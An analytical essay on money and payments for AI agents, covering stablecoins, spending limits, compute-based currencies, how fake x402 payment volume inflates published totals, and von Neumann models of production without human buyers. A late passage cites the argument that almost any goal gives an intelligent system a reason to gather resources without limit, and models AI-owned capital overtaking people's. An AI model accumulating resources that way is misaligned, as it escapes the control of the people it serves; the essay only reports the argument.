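Stablecoins are the usual candidate for AI agents' money. In *The next-generation monetary and financial system* (2025), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, judged them on three things it thinks money needs (singleness, elasticity and integrity) and found that they fell short. BIS's *Anchoring trust in money* (2026) adds a common unit of account as a second foundation beside singleness, and puts more weight on whether payment systems connect with one another.

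Stablecoins easily meet the unit-of-account requirement because they use an existing currency's unit. By value, 99.4% of stablecoins backed by ordinary currencies track the US dollar.

Singleness means that a dollar is worth a dollar whoever issued it. Bank deposits have this property because banks settle with one another in central bank money at face value. Stablecoins don't settle on a central bank's books, their market price drifts from a dollar (usually only slightly), and redeeming them is often awkward. The same coin on two blockchains is in effect two assets, so an agent holding USDC on one can't directly pay a seller that accepts it only on the other.

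The BIS's ideal is money that people accept with "no questions asked". AI agents need this a little less than people do, because they could check a coin's market price before every payment, which nobody does when buying coffee. Small deviations in price would then be tolerable in normal times. In a panic, the same checks would do harm, because every agent would see the price falling and refuse the coin at about the same time.

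Elasticity is a monetary system's ability to supply more money when it is needed for payments. A bank can create a deposit by making a loan, and a central bank can lend to the bank. A stablecoin issuer has to receive cash before it issues a coin, so somebody must fund every payment in advance. A business would find that restrictive, but a principal may well like it, since an agent with a $5 balance can't spend more than that.

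The integrity test is about keeping criminals out. Banks check who their customers are and can stop or reverse suspicious payments. On a public blockchain, anyone can hold coins in a wallet that no company manages. This is much of the reason coins suit software, and it is also BIS's main complaint. Issuers can freeze coins at particular addresses, and often have, but BIS doesn't accept this as a substitute for routine checks.

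BIS has a stake in money that runs through central banks. Its tests are also meant for money that could support a whole economy, and an agent spending a few dollars of USDC doesn't need money that meets that standard. Stablecoins were worth about $320 billion in total at the end of May 2026, and people used them mostly to trade cryptocurrencies. But if agents came to make most of the world's transactions, failures of singleness and elasticity would affect everyone.

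BIS notes that many of the programmable payment functions of stablecoins can run on existing systems, though people who argue for stablecoins also tend to assume that such payments need them. It would like banks to issue deposits as tokens that settle in central bank money. In Project Agorá, eight central banks and more than 40 regulated institutions have built a prototype for cross-border payments along these lines. Agents could use such deposits as easily as stablecoins, if banks let them.

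### A spending limit instead of money

A simpler view is that agents need only a capped budget from their principal's account, not money of their own. The principal already has a bank account or card, and a mandate like the one for the hiking boots can set the limits.

Most of the tools for this already exist. Davidovic and Tourpe describe payment companies that let an agent pay by a method its user has already approved, without seeing the card number. They also describe digital wallets that restrict how much an agent spends, how fast and with whom. It is hard to find a job that a present-day agent couldn't do within such limits, though Davidovic and Tourpe don't argue that the limits are all agents will ever need.

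Suppose a company lets its research agent spend up to $50 a day, and the agent gives each of four helper agents a budget of up to $5. If the helpers spend only $12 of that $20, the other $8 stays in the company's account. If every agent goes wrong, the company loses at most $50 that day. The agents can buy, compare prices and divide the work among themselves without owning any money.

An AI system can also manage larger sums capably when the money belongs to someone else. Davidovic and Tourpe cite earlier BIS research in which generative AI systems managed the cash that a bank uses for payments. Without special training, the systems kept a reserve and paid urgent bills first.

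Card fees on tiny purchases are a good reason to give an agent a wallet holding $50 of USDC instead of a card with a $50 limit, but the money still belongs to the principal. The choice matters more to the principal than to the agent, because wallet money leaves the principal's bank account in advance and is harder to get back.

The capped budget fails only when the agent has no principal. An agent that owns its own assets, as *The Agent Economy* proposes, would have no principal's account to draw on, so it would need its own money, as a person does. That need would arise only from a decision to let software own things, because agents can shop, pay and hire other agents without money of their own.

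### Money made of computing power

Elon Musk has predicted that power, mass and energy will replace traditional money. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disagreed, according to Lenta.ru's *С Маском не согласились по поводу потери деньгами значимости* (2026), a Russian news report that draws on the American tabloid TMZ. Musk's idea has some appeal for AI systems because they use computing and electricity. Whether it could work depends on what a unit of the new money entitles its holder to.

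Take a unit that buys a fixed amount of AI performance, for example correct answers to a set of science questions. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, which summarises a September 2026 study by that research group, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. That makes it 13 times cheaper each year. If the value of a claim simply follows this cost, a claim worth $100 today will be worth

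$100 × 13^(−*t*)

after *t* years. After one year that is $7.69, a loss of about 92%. After two years it is 59 cents.

A currency like this would be useless for loans. If the price of bread stayed the same in dollars, it would rise thirteenfold in the new unit every year. To break even in dollars after a year, a lender would need 13 units back for each unit lent, which is 1,200% interest.

The exact rate of the fall hardly matters. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at 5 to 10 times a year, which would still cut the claim's value by 80% to 90%. The paper also cites separate estimates of 24.5 and 3.23 times a year for two sets of mathematics problems. Even at the slowest of these rates, the claim would lose 69% of its value in a year.

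Unlike a claim on tasks, a claim on chip-hours would let its holder benefit when AI software improves. Suppose an hour on a chip rents for $2 and completes 100 tasks. If better software alone makes the work 13 times cheaper, the same hour completes 1,300 tasks. The price of a claim on 100 tasks then falls from $2 to about 15 cents, but the hour might still rent for $2, or more if demand has grown. In reality, part of the fall in cost comes from better hardware and economic forces such as competition, which can lower the rent of an older chip.

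The supply of computing is also growing fast, though the rate depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in one year the raw computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. The currency's designers would have to choose between such measures. A currency whose supply more than doubled in a year would normally lose value quickly. Demand for computing has so far outstripped supply, so a chip-hour could hold its value for a while, but nobody is responsible for ensuring that it does.

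A more basic problem with saving in chip-hours is that nobody can store them. If a chip sits idle for an hour, that hour of computing is lost. A claim on an hour next year is therefore a promise from the data centre's operator, and its value depends on the operator's ability to deliver.

Electricity is easier to define, since a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy everywhere. Progress in AI also has little direct effect on the cost of generating it. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a given AI performance has fallen faster than the cost of electricity ever did, so a claim on electricity should lose value far more slowly. But the price of power varies with the place, season and hour, and storing it is expensive. If wages and debts were in kilowatt-hours, a power shortage would make every debt harder to repay. A central bank could not relieve the shortage by lending more of the currency,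 because creating more would first require building new power stations.

| A claim on | When AI software improves | When chips improve | Main problem as savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of AI performance | Loses value | Loses value | At a 13-fold fall in cost, about 92% goes in a year |
| An hour on a particular chip | May hold or gain value | Tends to lose value | The chip ages, and nobody can store the hour |
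| A kilowatt-hour of electricity | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | The price depends on where and when |

### Budgeting in one unit and saving in another

AI tokens can be an excellent unit for setting limits, even though nobody should save in them. These tokens are fragments of text that a model reads or writes, and are unrelated to blockchain tokens. Rosalsky (2026) explains in *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* that AI companies measure use and bill customers in tokens. Software can count exactly how much of a limit such as "Use no more than two million tokens on this report" has been used, and the limit stays the same if the price of tokens changes.

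Losing value doesn't matter for a job that ends the same day, because a 13-fold annual fall is only about 0.7% a day. Over a month it is 19%, which anyone holding a reserve would notice. Zhang and Shang's energy worked as a budget of this kind, with a fixed charge for every call to a model.

Prepaid credit for a service has occasionally become money. In the 2000s, many Kenyans used mobile-phone minutes as a currency. AI credits could circulate in the same way if providers let customers transfer them and enough sellers accepted them. People would then have good reason to spend them quickly and keep their savings in something else.

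For now, agents price things in dollars, since nearly all x402 payments use USDC. A government might choose to create a special currency to keep agents' markets separate from everyone else's, but the agents don't need one. A firm whose agents spend heavily on computing has reason to worry about next year's prices, but it can agree now on a dollar price for computing it will use later, much as airlines do with fuel.

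## How to measure how much trade agents already do

Every x402 payment on a blockchain leaves a public record, so these payments are the easiest part of agents' trade to count. In the middle of 2025, the running total of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, was only about 1,500. It had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the analysis company Chainalysis reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

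Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied largely the same payments and concluded that the total is a very poor guide to adoption. From 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, they counted 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million. At most $20.3 million of that could be trade between independent parties. Only $187,861 was paid to services they could name by payers they couldn't link to those services.

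To get from the large figure to the small one, somebody has to find the payments, work out who made each one, remove payments that payers made to themselves, and group the wallets that belong together. The last and hardest step is to work out which of the remaining payers are AI agents.

### Finding the payments

Nothing on a blockchain labels a payment as x402. The agent's request and the server's reply pass directly between two computers, and only the signed authorisation to move USDC reaches the chain. Other businesses use the same kind of authorisation, so Ling and colleagues counted a payment only if it used this authorisation and a known facilitator had submitted it. They combined two public lists to get 30 facilitators.

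The choice of rule changes the total enormously, as their figures for Base over the same 280 days show:

| What to count | Total |
|---|---|
| All USDC sent by any address that ever submitted a signed authorisation | $42.3 billion |
| All USDC moved by signed authorisation | $772.1 million |
| Signed authorisations that a listed facilitator submitted | $44.1 million |
| The part of that paid to services in Coinbase's public catalogue | $13.3 million |
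| The part of that from payers with no known link to the service | $187,861 |

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) applies roughly the second rule to five blockchains for August 2026. It counts 18.3 million payments worth $2.59 billion, but 88% of the money went through a single contract that moves USDC between blockchains. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, says those transfers have nothing to do with agents.

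A count based on a list of facilitators can instead be too low, because it misses payments made through unlisted ones. Lists also go out of date. Bitquery found that the one address publicly labelled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator had settled nothing on Base in the period it studied. Twenty other wallets, all funded from the same source, had submitted nine out of ten payments.

Coverage of other blockchains is patchier. Solana has no distinct record for this type of payment, so Ling and colleagues counted every USDC transfer for which a known facilitator had paid the network fee. The total was 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million, which they treat as an upper bound. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reports a large monthly count on a blockchain that neither study covers.

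Some databases stop at this first step. Dune, a blockchain data service, classifies all such payments as commerce between businesses and marks its confidence as "high", according to its documentation, *Agentic payments*. But the same wallet was both sender and recipient in a fifth of the payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base.

### Finding who paid

The facilitator submits the payment, so the blockchain records the facilitator's address as the sender. The 129 senders on Base are therefore facilitators' addresses rather than customers'. The payer is the wallet that signed the authorisation. Ling and colleagues found 491,587 such wallets, paying 116,781 recipients.

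Counting wallets doesn't tell us how many customers there are, because one person can create thousands of wallets in an afternoon. The 112 busiest wallets accounted for just over half of all payments. When Ling and colleagues grouped the wallets by who appeared to operate them, three operators accounted for more than half.

### Payments that go nowhere

Payments from a wallet to itself are the easiest to rule out. A wallet holding $1 can pay itself a million times, adding a million payments and $1 million to the totals while still holding the same dollar. Self-payments made up 20.13% of all payments on Base. Nearly all came from three wallets that started in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another on the 28th.

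A slightly more elaborate version is a closed loop, in which an operator gives money to a set of wallets, the wallets pay it all to a collecting address, and that address returns it to the operator. Ling and colleagues found four loops in which no money went anywhere else. They call self-payments and closed loops "fictitious". Together, these account for 21.20% of payments and 54.08% of the money.

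A little money leaves most loops. In the largest, one funder gave each of 337 wallets either $40 or $50 to start. The wallets made 31.55 million payments to an address run by an operator called lnpay. That address took in $415,765 and sent $408,848, or 98.34%, back to the funder. Because the loop was not perfectly closed, Ling and colleagues put these payments in a separate class, "internal settlement".

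To assign payments to this class, they looked for wallets that shared a funder with very few other businesses, or whose addresses matched in ways that chance would not produce. They excluded exchanges and other companies that fund wallets for the general public, because otherwise everyone who withdrew money from the same exchange would have looked like one operator.

| Class | Share of payments | Value | Average payment |
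|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: the same wallet on both sides, or a fully closed loop | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 82 cents |
| Internal settlement: payer and recipient in one linked group | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 9 cents |
| Unattributed: no link found | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 63 cents |

Ling and colleagues sometimes describe the first two classes together as operators paying their own addresses. This goes further than their evidence, because they define the internal class without claiming that one party controls each group. Their more cautious calculation counts payments as internal only when something besides shared funding links the wallets. This lowers the two classes' combined share of payments from 84.98% to 72.38%.

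### Why the usual fraud checks fail

Wash trading is when someone trades with themselves to make a market look busy. Analysts have long looked for it by searching for accounts that trade identical amounts at regular intervals, get their money from one source and deal with hardly anyone else. This works when honest customers are people, because people sleep, change their minds and shop around.

An honest AI agent may fail all of those checks. It might buy a price update every minute, day and night, and always pay the seller's fixed charge of a tenth of a cent. The company that supplies its wallet might fund thousands of other agents from the same account. If the agent needs only one kind of data, it has no reason to use a second seller.

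Excluding wallets that were used once and then abandoned would remove mostly the wrong ones, though another common assumption is that such wallets are probably fake. Only about 2% of payers in the fictitious and internal classes were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all payers. Someone who sets up hundreds of wallets to make payments has good reason to keep using them.

Payments on the blockchain Polygon show how hard it is to tell real trade by agents from inflated figures. Four Pillars, a research firm, found that 30 new wallets made about 1.93 million payments in the last two weeks of January 2026. Nearly all the payments were for exactly 1 cent and went to the same address, and each wallet made about the same number. All 30 wallets slowed sharply at the start of February. The address handles payments for AIsa, a platform where agents buy data from X and similar sites. Four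 Pillars thought the payments might be for real, scheduled data collection or might be an attempt to inflate the figures, but it could not tell which from the blockchain.

The same uncertainty applies to lnpay, whose product page also carries AIsa's name. A platform that supplies agents' wallets and also sells them data might reasonably send the payments it receives back to the account that funds the wallets. Its customers could be paying by card, with the blockchain payments used to track their usage internally. Even then, the 31.55 million recorded payments would not be separate sales between independent parties.

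Ling and colleagues base their main test on where the money ends up, because that doesn't depend on whether the payer behaves like a machine. If the money never leaves a linked group, nobody outside the group has sold anything.

### From $187,861 to $20.3 million

The upper figure, $20.3 million, is everything on Base that Ling and colleagues could not prove fictitious. It includes the internal class, which may not be real trade. Without that class, the maximum falls to $12.8 million.

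The lower figure depends on Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services, which is much less substantial than it looks. Its 25,163 entries for Base led to only 811 payment addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Two addresses accounted for 77% of the entries and had earned about $2,234 between them.

The $187,861 is what unlinked payers sent to services in this catalogue, about $670 a day. It isn't a strict minimum for independent trade, because some buyers and sellers may have links that weren't found, and some of the money could still be fake. The figure also excludes sellers outside the catalogue, who may have real customers. The range is so wide because the blockchain shows which address received the money but not whether anyone got anything for it.

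Ling and colleagues tried to narrow the range by having seven people label 500 sampled payers as genuine or manufactured, judging by their behaviour. Models trained on those labels flagged 87.82% of payers in the unattributed class as behaving like manufactured ones. This figure deserves little weight because the labellers relied on patterns, such as payment frequency and size, that legitimate software shares with fake traffic. The researchers also warn of this bias.

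### Which payers are AI agents

Even an independent payment for a real service may not come from an AI agent. A script that buys a weather forecast every hour leaves the same record as an agent that decides to buy one. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) tried to distinguish scripts from agents for TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain transactions.

Hodge began with $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Hodge then screened out wallets paying themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers, which left $25.62 million. These screens are looser than Ling and colleagues' grouping of wallets, since a seller paid by 337 linked wallets would pass the ten-buyer minimum.

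Hodge then applied two tests for agents:

- **The permissive test** accepts a payer whose average payment was under $1 and whose payments varied in size. The reasoning is that an agent tries different services, while a script pays the same price over and over. This gives 7.5% of the screened total: 0.075 × $25.62 million, or about $1.9 million.
- **The strict test** also requires the pattern to continue for months. The payer must either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. This gives 0.6%, or about $154,000.

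The result is at most 3.6% of the original $52.7 million, and 0.3% under the strict test. Hodge also puts agents' spending at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. The strict total averages about $9,600 a month over the study's 16 months, so the monthly figures seem to be based on the strict test.

Neither test can identify an agent with much confidence. Hodge admits that a single-purpose agent paying a fixed price would look like a script. The permissive test also excludes any payer whose average purchase is $1 or more, so it would miss an agent that bought only $140 boots. A payer can also pay varying prices without comparing sellers. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had paid 183,820 different prices, all to one address, and charges based on computing use could easily produce that pattern. The $1.9 million is therefore a rough guess, and the true figure could be higher.

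Ling and colleagues found indirect evidence about who was behind the more ordinary purchases. For each busy payer, they measured how much its activity rose and fell over 24 hours, with 0 meaning no daily rhythm. The median was 0.79 for customers of services in the catalogue, 0.12 for payers in the internal class and 0.08 for those in the fictitious class. Software is making the catalogue purchases, but apparently mostly while particular people are awake and giving it work.

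That is a reassuring sign of real demand, but it would be a misleading test for a machine economy. Agents working for other agents would have no reason to stop at night, so their trade would look much like the fake traffic.

### Why the published totals disagree

The two large studies report roughly the same total before any screening. Ling and colleagues' totals for Base and Solana add up to $53.2 million, and Hodge's total for those two blockchains and Polygon is $52.7 million, although Hodge's study covers about seven more months. Most of the disagreement between the studies comes from what each analyst screens out.

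Visa reports 109.6 million x402 payments worth a total of $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026, based on a study it commissioned with the data company Artemis. These figures exclude what Artemis identified as wash trading and tests. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives the updated total of $19 million in August and adds that about 4,000 wallets accounted for around 90% of the spending. The $4 million increase over about four months is plausible, since CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* gives Artemis's adjusted total for May alone as $1.19 million. The monthly peak was $5.15 million, in November 2025.

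Dividing Visa's $15.0 million by its 109.6 million payments gives a mean of about 14 cents. Visa describes the average as "a fraction of a cent", which cannot be the mean but may well be true of a typical payment. Bitquery's median for Base in August was 0.6 cents, and a few large payments can pull the mean far above the median. The mean for MPP, Stripe and Tempo's protocol, is about 22 cents ($25,000 over 115,000 payments).

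Even the 14-cent average is doubtful. According to CryptoSlate, Artemis's adjusted count never exceeded 4.85 million payments in a month. Twelve months at that peak would make 58 million payments, just over half of Visa's 109.6 million, and would raise the average to about 26 cents. Either Artemis changed its filter between the two publications or Visa's figures combine a strictly filtered dollar total with a more loosely filtered payment count.

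Outsiders can't check the filter because Artemis keeps its rules secret to stop people from evading them. Four Pillars reports that the filter classed 64% of payments as "gamed" on average between early November 2025 and early February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. But Polygon's share of "real" payments rose sharply just as the 30 one-cent wallets became active, so the filter apparently counted their payments as real.

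Filtering matters over shorter periods too. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million using data from x402's own website, another data company found about $3 million on the blockchains, and Artemis's filter reduced that to $1.6 million. OSS Korea's thirty-day total of $24.24 million is very probably the same website figure, so it needs the same caution. Levine works for a16z crypto, which invests in digital assets, so he is unlikely to understate the market.

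| Source | Period | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 280 days to June 2026 | Base, before screening | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | 280 days to June 2026 | Base, not provably fictitious | $20.3 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Three blockchains, after screening | $25.62 million |
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | x402, after Artemis's filter | $15.0 million |
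| The Defiant | To August 2026 | x402, after Artemis's filter | $19 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Payers that look like agents | $154,000 to $1.9 million |

Only the last row is an attempt to measure agents' trade. The other rows show how much money moved through a system that agents can use, with varying amounts of fake traffic removed. Hodge's $1.9 million and Visa's $15.0 million are therefore not rival estimates.

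### Registered agents

Another approach is to count the agents themselves. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where anyone can list an agent, give it an identity and leave reviews of it. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) examined the registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May.

The study found about 173,000 registrations. Only about 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total, had a valid description file and at least one service that responded. The share was 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. On Ethereum, just 446 batch transactions created almost half of the registrations. Gong cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which also found many registrations but little activity.

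Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of agent reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as fake accounts acting in groups. After they removed those accounts' reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid review left. The median cost of manipulating an agent's reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

A later and larger study, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found 386,665 registrations across 26 blockchains in early August. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities and only 2% of the reviews, while Base had 11% of the identities and 79% of the reviews. Fake reviews could account for much of this difference, given what Xiong and colleagues found about Base's reviewers, though Jin and colleagues take it as a sign that agents on Base use the review system more actively.

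Jin and colleagues also sampled 605 wallets linked to registered agents that advertise tools for other AI systems, and 445 had sent at least one transaction in 2026. Almost all the transactions the researchers could classify were token transfers, permissions to move tokens, or trades on cryptocurrency exchanges. The agents with these wallets are probably active, but there is little sign that they are buying services.

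By late October, ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a page from a little-known tracking site, showed almost 1.7 million registrations, 12% of them with a readable description. Of the 39,843 wallets the site had seen making payments, it could match only 584 to a named agent. If those figures are right, registrations more than quadrupled in under three months, while registered agents remained a tiny minority of payers. The registry therefore provides weak support for Hodge's strict test, since an impostor can easily register and most genuine payers don't.

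### Payments that never reach a blockchain

All these figures leave out purchases that agents make by ordinary means, such as cards. Visa distinguishes between small payments from one piece of software to another and larger purchases for people, such as flights and subscriptions. It says the larger purchases suit existing card systems, but its summary does not include a figure for them. If an agent books a $400 flight by card, the purchase does not appear on a blockchain, even though it is more than all x402 agents spend on an average day under the strict test.

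Even the card network may not be able to identify the buyer as an agent. If the agent uses a registered card token, the network can count the purchase as an agent's, but if it fills in a web form with its principal's saved card details, the payment looks as though the principal made it.

Business purchases are even harder to see. A company may give its agents access to a data service under a monthly contract and pay by invoice. The agents could make a million requests, but the bank would record only one transfer and the blockchain would record nothing. Prepaid credit causes the same problem, because one card payment can cover thousands of requests. The seller knows how many requests came in but may not know whether an agent, a script or a person made them.

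The gap affects even the services x402 was meant for. Levine names companies that sell web scraping, browser sessions and image generation through x402, and all of them also take cards. A developer might try one through x402 for a cent, then subscribe if the agent uses it heavily. As an agent became more successful, a smaller share of its spending would show up on the blockchain.

Blockchain trackers miss some payments even in the newer schemes. MPP payments can settle by card or stablecoin, but Dune tracks only those that settle on Tempo's blockchain. Visa's *Agentic payments*, a live dashboard of both protocols, leaves out payments it has no label for.

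The on-chain total includes a lot of traffic that isn't trade and leaves out purchases that may be much larger, so it is neither a maximum nor a minimum for agents' trade. The range of $154,000 to $1.9 million is an estimate for x402 alone. A better estimate of all agent trade would need card networks to report purchases made with agents' tokens, and software companies to report how much of their paid use comes from agents.

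### Measures that are hard to fake

Inflating the number of payments takes little money. Ling and colleagues estimated the network fees for all 136.7 million payments at $355,583, or $142,996 from a larger sample, and the facilitators paid those fees. People also have a reason to inflate the number, because public rankings order services by number of payments and the prices of some digital tokens respond to stories about growing use.

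When Coinbase began charging for each settlement on 1 January 2026, daily payments on Base fell by about 684,000. A drop would be expected if free settlement had been encouraging worthless traffic. But some of the big groups of wallets were shutting down at about the same time, so the fee may not explain the whole drop.

A good measure should cost a lot to inflate:

| Measure | What it takes to inflate it |
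|---|---|
| Number of payments | A network fee of 0.1 to 0.3 cents each, which the facilitator may pay |
| Dollar volume | Sending the same money round again |
| Number of paying wallets | A small sum in each, most of which comes back |
| How long wallets stay active | Leaving the script running |
| Registered agents and their reviews | A few cents or less per review |
| Purchases from unrelated sellers | The full price of everything bought |

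Some of the measures this table lists as easy to fake could be taken as evidence of real customers. Grigera Naón reports that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes. Chainalysis found that about 90% of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days. Chainalysis may be right that developers are funding regular work, but an operator running hundreds of linked wallets would also fund them, start making payments immediately and top them up.

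Repeat business is more informative, provided the buyer and seller are unrelated. Bitquery followed the sellers on Base from July to August 2026:

| Payments received in July | Sellers | Still receiving payments in August |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 79,301 | 4.6% |
| 10 to 99 | 985 | 71.1% |
| 100 to 999 | 261 | 91.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 95 | 96.8% |

Jin and colleagues counted 84,314 sellers on Base over 30 days, about five for every buyer, and described a broad population of sellers. Bitquery's figures suggest that most of them made a few sales or tests and then stopped. Only about 1,340 sellers received ten or more payments in July, and 77% of those were still selling in August.

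How long payers stay active can still mislead if it is the only measure used. Payers in the class that Ling and colleagues label fictitious had a median active life of 220 days, compared with 16 days for customers of catalogue services. A seller whose only regular customers are its own wallets would therefore look unusually stable by this measure.

Requiring the two sides to be unrelated makes faking expensive. An operator with $10,000 can send it round its own wallets a hundred times, report $1 million in sales and still have nearly all of the $10,000. To buy $1 million of services from strangers, it would have to spend $1 million. Hodge's strict test comes fairly close to this requirement by checking for months of activity and more than one seller, but a payer can qualify by registering instead.

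A stronger version would first group linked wallets and then count buyers that return to several unrelated sellers month after month. It would also track what sellers do with their revenue. A seller that keeps it or spends it on computing or wages is better evidence of real trade than one that sends 98% back to the account that funded its customers.

Two companies could still cheat by buying from each other and arranging refunds privately. Audited accounts would help, because an auditor can ask about related companies and refunds, and check whether anybody received the service. If the same sellers recorded agents' purchases separately, the accounts would also show what they earn from agents through cards, invoices and prepaid credit.

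## Whether production could continue with few human buyers

AI agents' recorded spending is small, and most of it probably comes out of a person's or company's budget. An economy that ran mainly for AI systems would have to keep producing when people bought only a small part of what it made. A common objection is that it couldn't, because businesses need customers and most customers live on wages. If machines did all the work, the argument goes, people would have nothing to spend, and businesses would lose their sales and stop producing. Rushkoff (2025), in *When AIs become consumers*, illustrates this with Henry Ford, who understood that his assembly-line workers had to earn enough to buy a Ford.

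The objection leaves out the dividends, rents, pensions and benefits that people spend in addition to wages. If a country taxed its robot factories and sent everybody a cheque, the factories could employ nobody and still have millions of customers. This would not be a machine economy, because people would still be the final users. It is harder to see how production could continue if none of the buyers were people.

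Rushkoff thinks the owners of the big technology companies hope to sell to AI systems instead of people. The systems would earn cryptocurrency by doing jobs for corporations, then spend it on the energy, memory and processing power they need to do more jobs. That alone does not remove the need for human buyers, because the electricity an AI system buys in order to work is a cost of the job, and somebody still has to want the job done. If the corporations sell to people, production still depends on human buyers. The corporations could sell only to one another, but then they would have to supply all of one another's inputs and together produce more than they use up.

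### Steel, robots and nobody else

Scott Alexander imagined such a circle, with one company turning steel into mining robots and another using the robots to produce steel. John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945) describes mathematically an economy in which goods are made mainly from one another and production can be circular. He had presented the work at a Princeton seminar in 1932.

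The model is a list of processes. Each turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others over one period, and can run at any scale. Say that process *i* uses *a*ᵢⱼ of good *j*, makes *b*ᵢⱼ of it and runs at scale *x*ᵢ. If the whole economy is to grow by a factor α every year, then for every good *j*

α × Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ ≤ Σᵢ *b*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ

The left-hand side is how much of the good next year's production will need, and the right-hand side is how much this year's production makes. The problem is to find the largest α for which some combination of scales satisfies the inequality.

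In a hypothetical version of Alexander's two-company example, each robot takes 10 tonnes of steel and a year to make, then produces 14.4 tonnes of steel in a year before wearing out. The steel company starts with 100 robots and the robot company with 1,200 tonnes of steel.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 100 | 120 | 144 |
| Steel (tonnes) | 1,200 | 1,440 | 1,728 |

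At the end of the first year, the steel company has 1,440 tonnes of steel and no working robots, while the robot company has 120 robots and no steel. They trade all the steel for all the robots, at 12 tonnes per robot, and each company starts the second year 20% bigger. Nobody else has bought anything, and no stock is left unsold.

Each company has also made a 20% return, since it turned inputs worth 1,200 tonnes of steel into output worth 1,440. Von Neumann proved that the growth rate and the interest rate are always equal in this kind of economy, and that the available production processes determine both.

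So production does not logically require human buyers. But willing buyers aren't enough to sustain it. If each robot produced only 8 tonnes of steel before wearing out, Alexander's two companies would be just as eager to trade, but their businesses would shrink by about 11% a year. Von Neumann allowed for this case too. The companies could trade for ever only if their machines made more than they wore out, without outside help. Today's supply chains for robots and chips rely on many human workers.

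The model also generously assumes that doubling the inputs always doubles the output, and that natural resources and labour are unlimited. It leaves out money, so a sale can't fall through because a buyer is short of cash or afraid to spend. The model therefore shows that a closed circle is possible, but not that today's market economy could become one without a slump.

*Von Neumann's growth model* (De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi, 2012) applies the same mathematics to the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns nutrients into more *E. coli* without any buyers. To fit the cell, the model has to include matter that crosses its membrane. The steel and the robots would likewise need ore and energy from outside the circle.

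### Why the owners keep reinvesting

Von Neumann also assumed that workers consume only necessities and that everything left over goes back into production. In the steel example, whoever owns the 20% surplus reinvests all of it every year.

HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* explains what happens if the owners do, following a 1960 paper by the economist Michio Morishima. Workers spend all their wages, owners spend part of their profits, and the growth rate becomes

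growth = rate of return × share of profits saved

If the owners of the steel and robot companies took half the profits for their own enjoyment, the companies would grow 10% a year. If they took all the profits, the companies would stop growing and the machines would work entirely for their owners. The technology is the same in both cases, so no one could tell which kind of economy the machines belonged to by inspecting them.

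People may have ordinary reasons to reinvest nearly everything for a long time. De Martino and colleagues mention turnpike theorems, which show that people who want to get the most out of production over a long period should keep the economy close to its path of fastest growth. The theorems are named after American toll roads, because the quickest route for a long journey usually follows the motorway, even when the destination is miles from it. Decades of machines making machines could therefore still be a way to provide for human consumption later.

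Some owners may never consume the wealth they accumulate. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, assume that rich households enjoy holding wealth as well as spending it, and save a larger share as they get richer. Earlier research found that this assumption describes the saving of the top 1% of Americans well. The idea of final use is hard to apply to a billionaire who reinvests forever, because the billionaire wants the wealth but no person uses the output.

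An AI system that owned its assets would be a clearer case. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, cites the argument that almost any goal gives a sufficiently intelligent system a reason to gather resources without limit. Such a system could become wealthier than people without taking anything from them, by saving a larger share of its income. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all capital and save all their profits, people own the rest and save half of theirs, and both earn 20% a year on their capital. The systems' holdings grow 20% a year and people's grow 10%, so the systems own half of all capital after about 53 years. With a more realistic return of 5%, it takes about 190 years.

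### People and machines as rivals for the same resources

Economists normally treat people as consumers and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek instead treats both as entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that supply work in return. A server needs electricity to keep running just as a worker needs food, whether or not the server is conscious.

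Korinek also restores what von Neumann left out, a natural resource in fixed supply. The simplest version is in Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*:

output = *T*^α × (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)^(1 − α)

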